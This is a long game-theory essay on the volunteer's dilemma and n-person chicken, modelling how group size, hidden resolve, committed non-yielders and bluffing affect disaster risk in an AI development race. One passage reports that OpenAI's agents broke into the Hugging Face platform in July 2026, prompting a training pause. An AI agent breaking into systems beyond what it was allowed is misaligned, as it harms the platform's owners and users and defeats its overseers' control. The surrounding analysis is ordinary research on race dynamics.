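In *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2025) study how well off the players are rather than the chance of success. They prove that a larger group leaves no type worse off and makes types with high enough costs strictly better off, even when it makes success less likely.

The result follows from the cut-off equation. A player who yields gets v − c. A player who races loses v only if all its rivals race, and its expected loss equals c\* by the cut-off equation, so its expected payoff is v − c\*. Each type's expected payoff is therefore v minus the smaller of c and c\*. Adding players lowers c\*, which raises the expected payoff of types with costs above the new cut-off and doesn't change it for types below.

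When costs lie between 0.6 and 1, going from two players to ten raises the chance of disaster from 51% to 59%. A player with a cost of 0.6 yields in either group and gets a payoff of 0.40. A player with a cost of 0.8 races in either group, and its average payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.38. The extra disasters reduce the average benefit per player from 0.49 to 0.41, but the average cost each player bears falls further, from 0.19 to 0.03, because each player is much less likely to yield.

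Larger groups are still wasteful. Battaglini and Palfrey show that as the group grows, each member's expected payoff approaches that of a lone player with the lowest possible cost, but the gap shrinks more slowly than 1/n, so the total across all members keeps growing. With costs uniform on 0 to 1, the gap per player is 0.375 for two players, 0.16 for ten and 0.033 for a hundred, while the total rises from 0.75 to 1.6 to 3.3. Disaster becomes less likely in this example as the group grows, but it harms more people when it happens.

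A different rule would give players a higher average payoff. *Efficient Ethical Rules for Volunteer's Dilemmas*, also with private costs, examines which rule players would choose for everyone behind a "veil of ignorance", before learning what yielding would cost them. If everyone uses the same cut-off, the best rule replaces v in the cut-off equation with n × v, because a yielder saves all n players, not just itself. For ten players with costs uniform on 0 to 1, this raises the cut-off from 0.18 to 0.32 and reduces the chance of disaster from 14.5% to 2.2%. Players with costs between the two cut-offs would have to yield when they would rather race, so they would need a sense of duty or some enforcement to follow the rule.

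When failure is irreversible, there is a serious question whether the players' welfare is the right measure. One argument for it is that v can include everything a player would lose, even its whole future, in which case adding a further penalty for disaster may count the same loss twice. A very large v also makes disaster rare in any small group.

Even when disaster is rare, adding players can do more harm than good if outsiders also bear the loss. If costs stay between 0.6 and 1 but v rises to 100, each of two players yields 99% of the time and the chance of disaster is about 0.01%. With ten players, each yields 42% of the time and the chance is 0.45%, about 45 times as high. The average player is still better off by 0.07, because it bears the cost of yielding less often. An outsider who also stands to lose 100 but has no part in the decision doesn't share that benefit and is worse off by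 0.44 on average. If there are even a third as many outsiders as players, the outsiders' total losses exceed the players' total gains.

The comparison also depends on where the extra players came from. Battaglini and Palfrey compare a member of a large group with a member of a small one. If the eight newcomers were already exposed to the danger as bystanders, each averaged 99.99 before joining and averages 99.27 now. They lose ten times what the original two players gain, unless joining brings some benefit that the game leaves out, such as the profit that drew them into the industry.

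If a disaster would mostly harm people outside the game or people not yet born, the chance that nobody yields is a better measure than the players' welfare. If the players would bear nearly all of the harm and have valued it correctly, their welfare is a reasonable guide, and a somewhat higher risk of disaster can be worth it to them.

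## Finding who races when a second racer brings catastrophe

In n-person chicken, every player wants to be the only racer. Suppose a player who races alone gains w, but if two or more race, every player loses L, including those who yielded. A player's payoff then depends on how many of its rivals race.

| Rivals who race | Payoff from racing | Payoff from yielding |
|---|---|---|
| none | w | 0 |
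| one | −L | 0 |
| two or more | −L | −L |

A player does better by racing if no rival races, and by yielding if exactly one does. If two or more rivals race, the player loses L whatever it does.

Suppose each of the n − 1 rivals races with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that none of them races is (1 − q)^(n−1), and the chance that exactly one does is (n − 1)q(1 − q)^(n−2). The player should race if

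w × (1 − q)^(n−1) ≥ L × (n − 1)q(1 − q)^(n−2)

Dividing both sides by L and by (1 − q)^(n−1) leaves the player's resolve, r = w/L, on the left:

r ≥ (n − 1)q/(1 − q)

With five players and q = 0.1, there is a 66% chance that no rival races and a 29% chance that exactly one does. The ratio of the second chance to the first is 0.44, so a player with a resolve of 0.5 races and one with a resolve of 0.4 yields. The remaining 5% chance, that two or more rivals race, doesn't affect the decision.

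If the catastrophe harmed only the racers, that 5% would count against racing too, and the player would need a resolve of 0.52.

### Solving for the cut-off

Every type with a resolve above some cut-off r\* races, so q is the share of types above r\*. If resolve is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then q = 1 − r\*, and the cut-off solves

r\* = (n − 1)(1 − r\*)/r\*

or, rearranged, r\*² + (n − 1)r\* − (n − 1) = 0. With five players the solution is 0.828, so each player races 17% of the time. There is only one solution, because raising the cut-off increases the left side of the first equation and reduces the right side.

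For comparison, suppose everyone's resolve is known to be 0.5. Players then have to randomize, as in the volunteer's dilemma with known costs, and each races with probability 0.5/(n − 0.5). The table gives my calculations for both cases.

| Players | Cut-off r\* | Each races, resolve hidden | Average number of racers, resolve hidden | Catastrophe, resolve hidden | Catastrophe, all resolve known to be 0.5 |
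|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.76 | 0.146 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.828 | 0.172 | 0.86 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 0.908 | 0.092 | 0.92 | 0.232 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.261 | 0.091 |
| limit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.264 | 0.090 |

In both cases, each player becomes more cautious as the group grows. When resolve is known, this caution slightly more than offsets the effect of adding players, and the risk falls from 11% to 9%. When resolve is hidden, the caution only partly offsets it, and the risk rises from 15% to 26%. Hiding the players' types also reversed the effect of group size in the volunteer's dilemma, but there the risk rose with group size when types were known and fell when they were hidden.

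The reason is that the average number of racers depends on the resolve of the player at the cut-off. In a large group, q is small, so the right side of the racing condition is roughly the number of rivals a player expects to race. A player at the cut-off is indifferent when that number equals its own resolve. If everyone has a resolve of 0.5, the average number of racers settles near 0.5. If resolve varies, the more cautious types drop out as the group grows, so the player at the cut-off is increasingly reckless. Such a player keeps racing until it expects almost one rival to race.

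### The most reckless type sets the risk in a large group

Suppose the cut-off stayed clearly below the highest possible resolve, R, as players joined. A fixed share of types would go on racing, the expected number of racing rivals would grow without limit, and no player would have enough resolve to face them. So the cut-off has to climb towards R, and the average number of racers tends to R. With many players who each race very rarely, the number of racers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare independent events. The chance of two or more is then

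1 − (1 + R)e^(−R)

The next table gives the chance of catastrophe when resolve is spread evenly between 0 and R (own arithmetic).

| Highest possible resolve | 2 players | 5 players | 10 players | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

A resolve above 1 means that a player values winning alone more than it dreads the catastrophe. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives two reasons why someone building superintelligence might feel that way. The winner might get to use the resources of the reachable universe as it liked, and an individual who got there quickly could live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The formula requires resolve to have a maximum, so it cannot handle players with unlimited resolve, who would race at any odds.

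In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, the lowest possible cost sets the risk in a large group. Evidence about the average player isn't enough in either game, and the two games require evidence about opposite ends of the distribution. In n-person chicken, one would look for the developer who would gain most from being alone at the front, or the one least worried about disaster.

The group size at which reckless types start to matter depends on how rare they are. Suppose nine players in ten have a resolve between 0 and 1, one in ten has a resolve between 2 and 3, and nobody can tell which is which. In a group of five, the chance of catastrophe is 23%, only slightly above the 21% without reckless types, because ordinary players race less and offset most of the extra danger. In a group of twenty, the chance is 59% instead of 25%, because ordinary players have already stopped racing and can't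 offset the danger any further. An analyst who studied only small groups could therefore wrongly conclude that a few reckless players are harmless.

### What uncertainty about recklessness can mean

People often say that uncertainty about rivals makes a race more dangerous. In this game, the claim could mean that players really differ in resolve, that they misjudge how reckless their rivals are, or that they believe disaster is coming anyway, and these have different effects.

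When all players know that the average resolve is 0.5, a wider spread around it raises the chance of catastrophe. If everyone's resolve is within 0.1 of the average, the chance is about 12% at every group size. If it is within 0.3, the chance rises from 13% with two players to 18% with ten. The danger rises because fewer than half the players race, so the player at the cut-off has more resolve than average. If uncertainty left the share of racers the same as when resolve was known, that player would strictly prefer to race. For a symmetric spread, this holds whenever the average resolve is below n − 1. With two players, a wider spread can lower the danger, but only if the average player values winning alone more than it fears a catastrophe.

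Mistakes about rivals' average resolve can matter far more than the spread of resolve. Suppose five players have resolve between 0 and 1, but all believe their rivals' resolve runs from 0 to some other maximum and play the equilibrium that would follow if they were right (own arithmetic).

| Believed maximum | Cut-off | Each player races | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (rivals seem too cautious) | 0.68 | 32% | 51% |
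| 1 (correct) | 0.83 | 17% | 21% |
| 1.2 (rivals seem too reckless) | 0.97 | 3% | 1% |

If developers overestimate their rivals' recklessness by a fifth, the danger almost disappears, but if they underestimate it by a fifth, the danger more than doubles. False reassurance causes crashes in chicken, so a campaign to convince each developer that its rivals are responsible would increase the danger if they weren't.

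Thinking rivals reckless makes a player yield. The seemingly more extreme belief that disaster is coming anyway leaves the cut-off unchanged but reduces what is at stake in the choice. Suppose a player thinks there is some chance, d, that at least two rivals will race whatever happens. In that event it loses L whether it races or yields, so the comparison depends only on the remaining 1 − d. With less at stake, a minor benefit of racing can decide the choice.

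With L = 100, w = 20, five players and q = 0.1, yielding is better than racing by about 16 on average. If a racer also collects a side benefit of 4 even when catastrophe follows, such as a few good years of revenue, the player still yields. But if the player believes there is a 75% chance that others will cause the disaster regardless, the advantage of yielding, before counting the side benefit, drops to about 4. The side benefit then offsets it, and a player any more pessimistic than that races.

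The claim that "someone else will build it anyway" can support opposite conclusions. If exactly one rival is sure to race and a second racer would cause the disaster, the player has the strongest possible reason to yield. If two rivals are sure to race, or if one is and a single racer is enough to cause the disaster, yielding won't prevent it.

### Whether a reckless rival makes others yield or race

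Economists call actions *strategic substitutes* if players are less inclined to take them the more they expect others to, and *strategic complements* if players are more inclined to. In ordinary chicken, racing is a substitute, because a driver who thinks the other won't swerve has a reason to swerve. Arms build-ups can be complements, because a country that would prefer to stay unarmed may buy weapons if it expects its neighbour to.

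The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström have studied both cases for two players with private types. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, let each player choose between a hawkish and a dovish action. Being a hawk against a dove brings a benefit μ. Being a dove against a hawk costs d. The hawkish action also has a cost c, which only the player itself knows. If the rival is a hawk with probability p, a player should be a hawk when

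c < μ(1 − p) + dp

The right side averages the advantage a hawk might win and the harm it might avoid. This average rises with p if d > μ, making the actions complements, and falls with p if μ > d, making them substitutes.

When p rises from 20% to 80%, with μ = 0.2 and d = 0.6, the cut-off cost increases from 0.28 to 0.52, so more types become hawks. If μ = 0.6 and d = 0.2 instead, the cut-off falls from 0.52 to 0.28. The same news about a rival has opposite effects, depending on whether players mainly want to exploit a weak rival or mainly fear that a strong one will exploit them.

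Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show in *Arms Races and Negotiations* how a very small number of aggressive players can be enough to start a conflict when decisions to arm are complements. Some rare types arm whatever their rival does. Players who need only slight provocation arm because they might be facing one of those types. Players who need a little more provocation then arm because they might be facing someone from either group, and so on.

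Suppose μ = 0.1, d = 1, and the cost of arming is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.97. Only the 5% of types with costs below 0.1 want to arm against a peaceful neighbour. But once players take those types into account, 11% of types arm, then 16%, then 21%, and so on until everyone arms. If the lowest cost were 0.11 instead, no type would arm against a peaceful neighbour, so peace would also be an equilibrium.

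Talking can help even when promises can't be enforced. Baliga and Sjöström show that if the types who always arm are rare enough, exchanging messages can cut the probability of an arms race from one to nearly zero. Every type wants its rival to stay unarmed, so it isn't obvious why anyone would believe the messages. In their equilibrium, the toughest and the most peaceful types both send a friendly message. Those in between send a hostile one because they most value knowing what the other side will do, and they can be sure of that after a hostile message.

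In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2009), Baliga and Sjöström call the undecided players in chicken "opportunists" because they want to do the opposite of their rival. Opportunists who are nearly doves back down for fear of meeting a committed hawk. This encourages those who are nearly hawks to be aggressive, which makes more of the others back down. A player with a public reputation for hostility therefore gets its way more often, so players have an incentive to acquire one. With complements, a hostile reputation provokes the rival instead, because the player known to be less hostile feels more threatened and becomes aggressive more readily.

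Hidden types can also remove the lopsided equilibria, in which each player has a fixed role. Baliga and Sjöström's conditions for this require types to vary widely enough that some players would make the same choice whatever their rival did. The resolve game above doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody in it would race against a rival who was certain to race. In one equilibrium, therefore, a single recognized leader always races and the rest always yield, with no risk of catastrophe. The percentages in the tables assume that the players have no such leader.

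When the players' types share a common cause, chicken may have no single cut-off between the types that race and the types that back down. The volunteer's dilemma can lack a single cut-off for the same reason. Suppose two countries dispute an oil field, and each is more hostile the more valuable it thinks the field is. A very hostile country may then expect a very hostile rival and back down, while a milder country expects a milder rival and races. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* proves that a unique equilibrium emerges in one class of games with substitutes, which includes market entry and public goods provision, but it describes such games as much more intricate than games with complements.

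With more than two players and shared harm, racing is a substitute as long as rivals act independently, because a higher q always raises the resolve a player needs to race. However, a player has a reason to yield only if exactly one rival races, since yielding can't prevent the catastrophe once two rivals are racing. If rivals tend to race together, perhaps because one government is pushing all of them, learning that they are reckless might therefore make a player less willing to yield.

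Outsiders often can't tell which kind of game two sides are in. Baliga and Sjöström cite Jaeger and Paserman's finding that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence either had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. The same two countries can be in both kinds of game at once. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, treat sending troops to occupy disputed land as a game of substitutes, since each side hopes the other will give way. A surprise attack is a game of complements if striking first is an advantage, since each side may attack only because it fears the other will.

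The distinction between complements and substitutes matters for anyone who tries to influence a race by speaking in public. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* adds an outsider who knows how tough one of the players is and can only talk. With complements, an outsider who wants conflict can set off a spiral that makes both players more aggressive, but one who wants peace has no influence. With substitutes, only an outsider who wants peace can influence the players. For example, a peace rally makes the rival more aggressive, which leads the rally's own side to back down.

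### Which game AI developers are in

With two players, who races depends on what each developer would do if its rival held back and what it would do if its rival raced.

| Game | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | race | yield |
| Stag hunt | yield | race |
| Prisoner's dilemma | race | race |
| Harmony | yield | yield |

The stag hunt is a game of complements, named for hunters who can catch a stag together but will each go after a rabbit if they expect the others to leave. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players race whatever they expect the other to do, though both would be better off if neither raced.

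AI executives' statements mostly point to the stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both and build a model in which, at high enough risk, a firm stops only if its rival does. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint.

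These statements are weaker evidence than they look. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also ask for restraint that binds everyone. And a developer in a game of chicken gains if its rivals believe it can't stop, so it has a reason to say so whether or not it is true.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI didn't wait for its rivals to pause, but it was reacting to what its own systems had done, so the pause is weak evidence of how it would respond to a more reckless competitor.

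Analysts also disagree. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that two countries are likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they perceive, and that cooperation is more stable when the risks are larger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, partly on the grounds that racing makes the rival more likely to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is low and a stag hunt when it is higher.

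Chicken never arises in that last model because if a rival races, its AI may bring doom whether or not the player joins in. Holding back therefore saves nobody and gives up the chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds conditions under which one country races while the other pauses, as in chicken, but there the country that pauses is the frontrunner, which can be careful and still have a good chance of winning.

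Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many racers it takes to cause a catastrophe. AI development resembles chicken if catastrophe requires a second racer. But if a single developer could lose control of its system with no one else racing, a rival's recklessness is no reason to yield, and racing alone may not be attractive.

Resolve also depends on how bad it is to lose. So far, a player who yields to a lone racer has lost nothing. If it loses s instead, its effective resolve becomes w/(L − s). With w = 20 and L = 100, a player who doesn't mind losing has a resolve of 0.2, but one who would lose 60 has a resolve of 0.5. As s approaches L, resolve grows without limit, and once s exceeds L, the player races whatever its rivals do. An article from the Lowy Institute describes Washington and Beijing as trapped in such a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but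 fear the other side getting it first even more. Fear of losing can therefore turn chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, but not into a stag hunt, because in a stag hunt a developer wouldn't want to race alone.

Some American officials do talk as though losing were the worse outcome. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI controlled by China, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment (AI that doesn't quite do what people intend). They treat China's determination as a reason to speed up, but a player in a game of chicken would treat it as a reason to slow down. If they have overestimated that determination, their mistake makes the race more dangerous, whereas the same mistake nearly eliminated the risk in the five-player chicken example.

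Complements seem to better describe the danger that worries the laboratories most, losing control of a very capable system. One such system might be enough for disaster, and the people in charge say they would stop if others did. Chicken fits better where the harm comes from several developers cutting corners at once. Evidence that a rival is reckless should make developers more careful if they fear being the second to rush, but it will probably make them hurry if they think one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster for everyone.

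## Adding players who will never yield

Every player so far would yield if the odds were bad enough. Some real players wouldn't. A founder may have staked everything on finishing first, or a company may have signed contracts that it can't escape. Such a player is a *committed non-yielder*, and races whatever the others do. Suppose each player is committed with probability z, independently of the rest. Everyone knows z, but only the player itself knows whether it is committed. The other players are *strategic*, meaning that they pick the better action given what they expect of their rivals. (All figures below are own arithmetic unless they come from a named source.)

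### When one yielder is enough

In the volunteer's dilemma, a strategic player cares how often its rivals race but not why. If everyone knows the costs, players are indifferent when the chance that all their rivals race is c/v. Each rival must therefore race with probability (c/v)^(1/(n−1)), whether it is committed or not. If p is the chance that a strategic player yields, this means

z + (1 − z)(1 − p) = (c/v)^(1/(n−1))

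When the probability z that a player is committed to never yielding goes up, the probability p that a strategic player yields rises just enough to keep the overall chance that a given player yields the same. For example, suppose there are five players and the cost of yielding is a tenth of the benefit. Without committed players, each player yields 44% of the time, and the chance that nobody yields is 5.6%. If each player has a 30% chance of being committed, the strategic ones yield 63% of the time, and the chance that nobody yields is still 5.6%.

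The offset ends when strategic players always yield, which happens when z reaches (c/v)^(1/(n−1)). Above this limit, disaster happens only if every player is committed, so its probability is z^n. In the five-player example the limit is 56%, and if 70% of players are committed, the chance of disaster is 17%. With two players the limit is 10%. Having 20% of players committed raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 4% with two players but doesn't change it with five.

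With private costs, the offset is only partial. A committed player acts like someone whose cost of yielding is greater than v, so the share of players with costs below the cut-off shrinks from F(c\*) to (1 − z)F(c\*):

c\* = v × [1 − (1 − z)F(c\*)]^(n−1)

The table gives the chance that nobody yields when v = 1, costs are uniform on 0 to 1 and 20% of players are committed. In the middle column, the strategic players don't know that anyone is committed and so don't adjust.

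| Players | None committed | 20% committed, nobody expects it | 20% committed, everyone expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.360 | 0.309 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.288 | 0.235 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.220 | 0.170 |

The example of a player with a cost of 0.3 in a five-player game shows why the strategic players don't make up the whole difference. Without committed players, there is a 28% chance that its four rivals all race, so it races. With committed players, the chance is 31%, so it yields. If the strategic players made up the whole difference, the chance would return to 28% and this player would race again.

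Larger groups are still safer in this example, because each newcomer might be a strategic player with a very low cost. Even if half of all players are committed, the chance that nobody yields falls from 44% with two players to 23% with ten. A z of 0.2 is plausible when the stakes are small, because many of Bergstrom and colleagues' subjects refused to help even when nobody else could.

A player who never yields affects the others in the same way as an absent player. Hillenbrand and Winter (2017), in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, solve the volunteer's dilemma for players who don't know how many others there are. They compare a group of exactly three with a group that is equally likely to have one, three or five members. When yielding costs 40% of the benefit, the predicted chance that a player yields is 36% in the first group and 58% in the second, although the average size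 is the same. The chance is higher in the second group because a player has a one in three chance of being alone, with no one else to yield.

Hillenbrand and Winter also rule out lopsided equilibria because the designated volunteer may be absent. A small chance that the designated player is committed isn't enough to rule these equilibria out. Suppose yielding costs half of v, and everyone expects one particular player to yield although there is a 20% chance that it is committed. By relying on that player, each of the others loses 0.2v on average, which is less than the 0.5v cost of yielding, so they race. The chance of disaster is then 20% at any group size. If the chance of commitment were 60%, the others would no longer rely on a single player, but they might still rely on two, since the chance that both are committed is only 36%.

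### When a second racer brings catastrophe

In n-person chicken, a strategic player still races if its resolve is at least (n − 1)q/(1 − q), where q is the chance that a given rival races for any reason. If resolve is uniform on 0 to 1, then q = 1 − (1 − z)r\*, and the cut-off solves

(1 − z)r\*² + (n − 1)(1 − z)r\* − (n − 1) = 0

With ten players and z = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.952, compared with 0.908 when nobody is committed. Strategic players race about half as often, and the chance of catastrophe hardly changes, though it changes a great deal in larger groups.

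| Players | Strategic players who race, 5% committed | Catastrophe, none committed | Catastrophe, 5% committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 0.146 | 0.153 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.232 | 0.247 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.257 | 0.721 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.261 | 0.963 |

When nobody is committed, the average number of racers in a large group settles near the highest possible resolve, which is 1 here. Committed players take up part of that number and strategic players back down to make room for them. With twenty players and z = 0.05, there is one committed player on average, so there is no room left and every strategic player yields. Anyone who joins after that can only add to the danger. The risk is now the chance that two or more players are committed:

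1 − (1 − z)^n − nz(1 − z)^(n−1)

The average number of committed players, nz, is 2.5 in a group of fifty and 5 in a group of a hundred. As this average grows, the chance that fewer than two players are committed approaches zero, so catastrophe becomes almost certain. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, a larger group is less likely to consist only of committed players.

If the highest possible resolve is R, strategic players stop racing once the group has at least 1 + R(1 − z)/z members. For R = 1 this threshold is 1/z, which is 100 players if 1% are committed and 5 if 20% are.

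The offset runs out in smaller groups when the strategic players are cautious, because they race less to begin with and so have less racing to give up. If everyone knows that all strategic players have a resolve of 0.5, and 5% of players are committed, the offset is exact in groups of up to ten players and gone at eleven. In a group of twenty, committed players raise the chance of catastrophe from 9% to 26%.

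### When one cause commits several players

So far, each player's commitment has been independent of the others'. But a war could lead a government to forbid all its companies to slow down, and an investor in several companies could insist that they all press on. In the extreme case, one cause commits either every player or none. The table compares this case with independent commitment when z = 0.05, counting only the catastrophes that committed players would cause if everyone else yielded.

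| Players | Independent, one yielder is enough | Independent, a second racer brings disaster | One common cause, either game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 9% | 5% |
| 50 | almost 0 | 72% | 5% |

As with shared mistakes, a common cause of commitment removes the protection that extra players give in the volunteer's dilemma, and the risk stays at 5% however many join. In n-person chicken, a common cause is worse than independent commitment for groups of up to seven and better for larger ones.

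A common cause also removes the offset. Strategic players back down because they fear that a rival may be committed. If either everyone is committed or no one is, a player who is free to yield knows that its rivals are too, so it races as often as it would if committed players didn't exist. With ten players in the chicken example, the total risk is then 5% plus 95% of the usual 23%, or about 27%, compared with 25% when players' commitments are independent. With fifty players, it is 29% instead of 72%.

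Most real causes of commitment affect some players but not others. Suppose ten players form five alliances of two, and each alliance has a 5% chance of committing both its members. Under the second-racer rule, one committed alliance is enough for catastrophe, so the risk from committed players alone is 23%. With two alliances of five it would be 10%, and with ten independent players it would be 9%. Pairs are the most dangerous because they allow many separate causes of commitment, each of which is enough to supply both racers. The average share of committed players is 5% in all three cases, so an analyst who knows only that average can't tell them apart.

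### Why a player might choose to be committed

Some players are committed because they chose to be. In the usual illustration, which *Strategic moves and commitment* retells, one driver in a game of chicken rips out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. The other driver sees this and now has to swerve to avoid a crash. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), the classic account of this tactic, argues that "weakness is often strength", because a bargainer who can't give way leaves the other side to do so.

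A commitment never to yield benefits a player only if the others can see it. In the volunteer's dilemma with known costs, a secretly committed player expects v − c, the same as a strategic player, as long as the offset works. If the others can see the commitment, they know that the yielder must come from among themselves. When yielding costs half the benefit, this raises the committed player's expected payoff from 0.5v to v in a group of two, to 0.6v in a group of five and to 0.54v in a group of ten. The gain shrinks because, in a large group, the others are almost as likely to yield without seeing the commitment.

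In n-person chicken, the gain doesn't shrink in this way. If one player is visibly committed, everyone else does best to yield, and the committed player wins the whole prize however many rivals it has. The others' yielding also prevents a catastrophe, so the first visible commitment makes the group safer. The danger is that a second player commits before seeing the first player's commitment.

Schelling illustrates this danger with bargainers who negotiate by letter. Each can make a final offer that is binding as soon as it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before receiving the other's letter, they are stuck with incompatible positions. A bargainer who can't receive messages has an advantage if the other side knows this, because news of a rival's commitment can't deter them from making their own.

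Suppose the players in n-person chicken can try to bind themselves before the game starts, without seeing whether the others are doing the same. If one of them ends up bound, the rest yield. If two or more do, catastrophe follows, and if nobody does, they play the ordinary game. When each rival ends up bound with probability m, trying to commit pays if

(w + u)/L ≥ (n − 1)m/(1 − m)

where u is what the player expects to lose in the ordinary game. This is the racing condition again, with commitment in place of racing. The chance to commit has therefore moved the game of chicken one step earlier, and players are slightly keener to commit than they would be to race, because committing also gets them out of the ordinary game if nobody else commits. With five players and a known resolve of 0.5, the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 17%. About 12 points come from players who bind themselves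 at the same time, and the other 5 from the ordinary game when nobody is bound.

The right-hand side of the condition also explains why players are more tempted to commit when their rivals seem likely to yield. In a group of five, if each rival has a 20% chance of being bound, only a player with an effective resolve of at least 1 should try to commit. If the chance is 5%, a resolve of 0.21 is enough. Strategic players who back down for fear of committed rivals therefore make commitment more profitable. Their caution offsets the effect of committed players in the short run, but it also gives others a reason to commit, so it may be a mistake to treat z as fixed.

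Economists have mostly studied this problem as one of dividing money, where a stalemate wastes the whole sum. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, trace the formal work to Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, in which both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands if their attempts are unlikely enough to succeed. They also cite Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, who showed in 2008 that a small cost of committing can make stalemate considerably more likely. One reason is that a bargainer whose rival leaves it a fair share can accept that share without committing, so those who pay to commit do so to demand more. If both sides try this and each attempt succeeds nine times in ten, the chance of stalemate is 81%.

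That figure would be too high for chicken. A bargainer whose rival demands everything does no worse in a stalemate than by giving in, and gains from holding out if the rival's commitment falls through. In chicken, a driver who meets a committed rival loses much more by crashing than by swerving, so each player in the five-player example ends up committed only about 12% of the time.

Miettinen and Vanberg extend the bargaining problem to more than two players, each of whom can try to commit to rejecting any deal that gives them less than a chosen amount. If every player must agree, some equilibrium always involves delay, and the delay gets worse as players are added. If the group can go ahead with even one player left out, the delay disappears, because players who demand too much risk being excluded. An international pause that needed every developer's consent would invite the same hold-outs.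 However, excluding a hold-out solves the problem only when the group is dividing money. A developer outside an agreement can still race, so the agreement prevents a catastrophe only if causing one takes more racers than there are outsiders.

People may also be less aggressive than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of subjects divide 12 euros. One subject proposed a division, and in one version of the game the other could first commit to a minimum share. In theory the second subject should have demanded 10 euros, since the proposer got only 2 if they failed to agree. Most demanded about half. When both could commit at the same time, they also settled on about half each, and they lost almost no money in the late rounds. An equal split is an obvious demand that both sides can make without conflict. Players in chicken have no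 such compromise if only one of them can safely race, so this experiment is only limited evidence that they would be less aggressive too.

The theory also doesn't always predict a stalemate. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, assumes that commitment comes from the cost of conceding, and finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once. In games with waiting, a commitment can also lapse over time. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), both sides start with incompatible commitments and agree when one decays. In a one-shot game, the players have already moved by the time a commitment could lapse.

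### Appearing to be committed

A player would do even better by seeming committed while remaining free to yield. A driver who throws out the steering wheel but hides a spare can frighten the rival into swerving, and can still swerve if the rival has no wheel. Because every strategic player would like to give this impression, rivals have reason to doubt anyone who claims to be committed. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 7* that strategic players in bargaining games with waiting either imitate the committed ones or concede.

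Schelling argues that the easiest way to make people believe a claim is to make it true. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than that. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. But Schelling also points out that the seller can pay the third party a little to cancel the bet, so a commitment by contract holds only if the other party to the contract refuses to renegotiate.

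Bluffing affects everyone's safety, because strategic players respond to the share of committed rivals they expect. Suppose that each of ten players in the chicken example has a 5% chance of being committed. With correct beliefs, the risk of catastrophe is 25%. If bluffs lead everyone to believe that 10% of players are committed, all the strategic players yield and the risk falls to 9%. If players have seen through so many bluffs that they believe nobody is committed, it rises to 41%. Successful bluffs thus make this group safer, but exposing them could leave it in more danger than if nobody had bluffed.

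### Players who cannot yield

A committed player may be unwilling or unable to yield. Kambe (2019), in *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type*, studies players who are unable to yield in a game with waiting. For example, a group needs someone to lead a project, but a member with a seriously ill relative might be unable to do it and have no way to prove this. In a one-shot game, rivals make the same decisions whether such a member is unable or unwilling, so the formulas above cover both cases.

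A founder who refuses to slow down might still be open to persuasion, but if the law required the company to continue, anyone who wanted it to slow down would have to persuade legislators instead. Players who are unwilling to yield can also deliberately make themselves unable to. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation, until the officials would lose their jobs if they accepted less than they had demanded.

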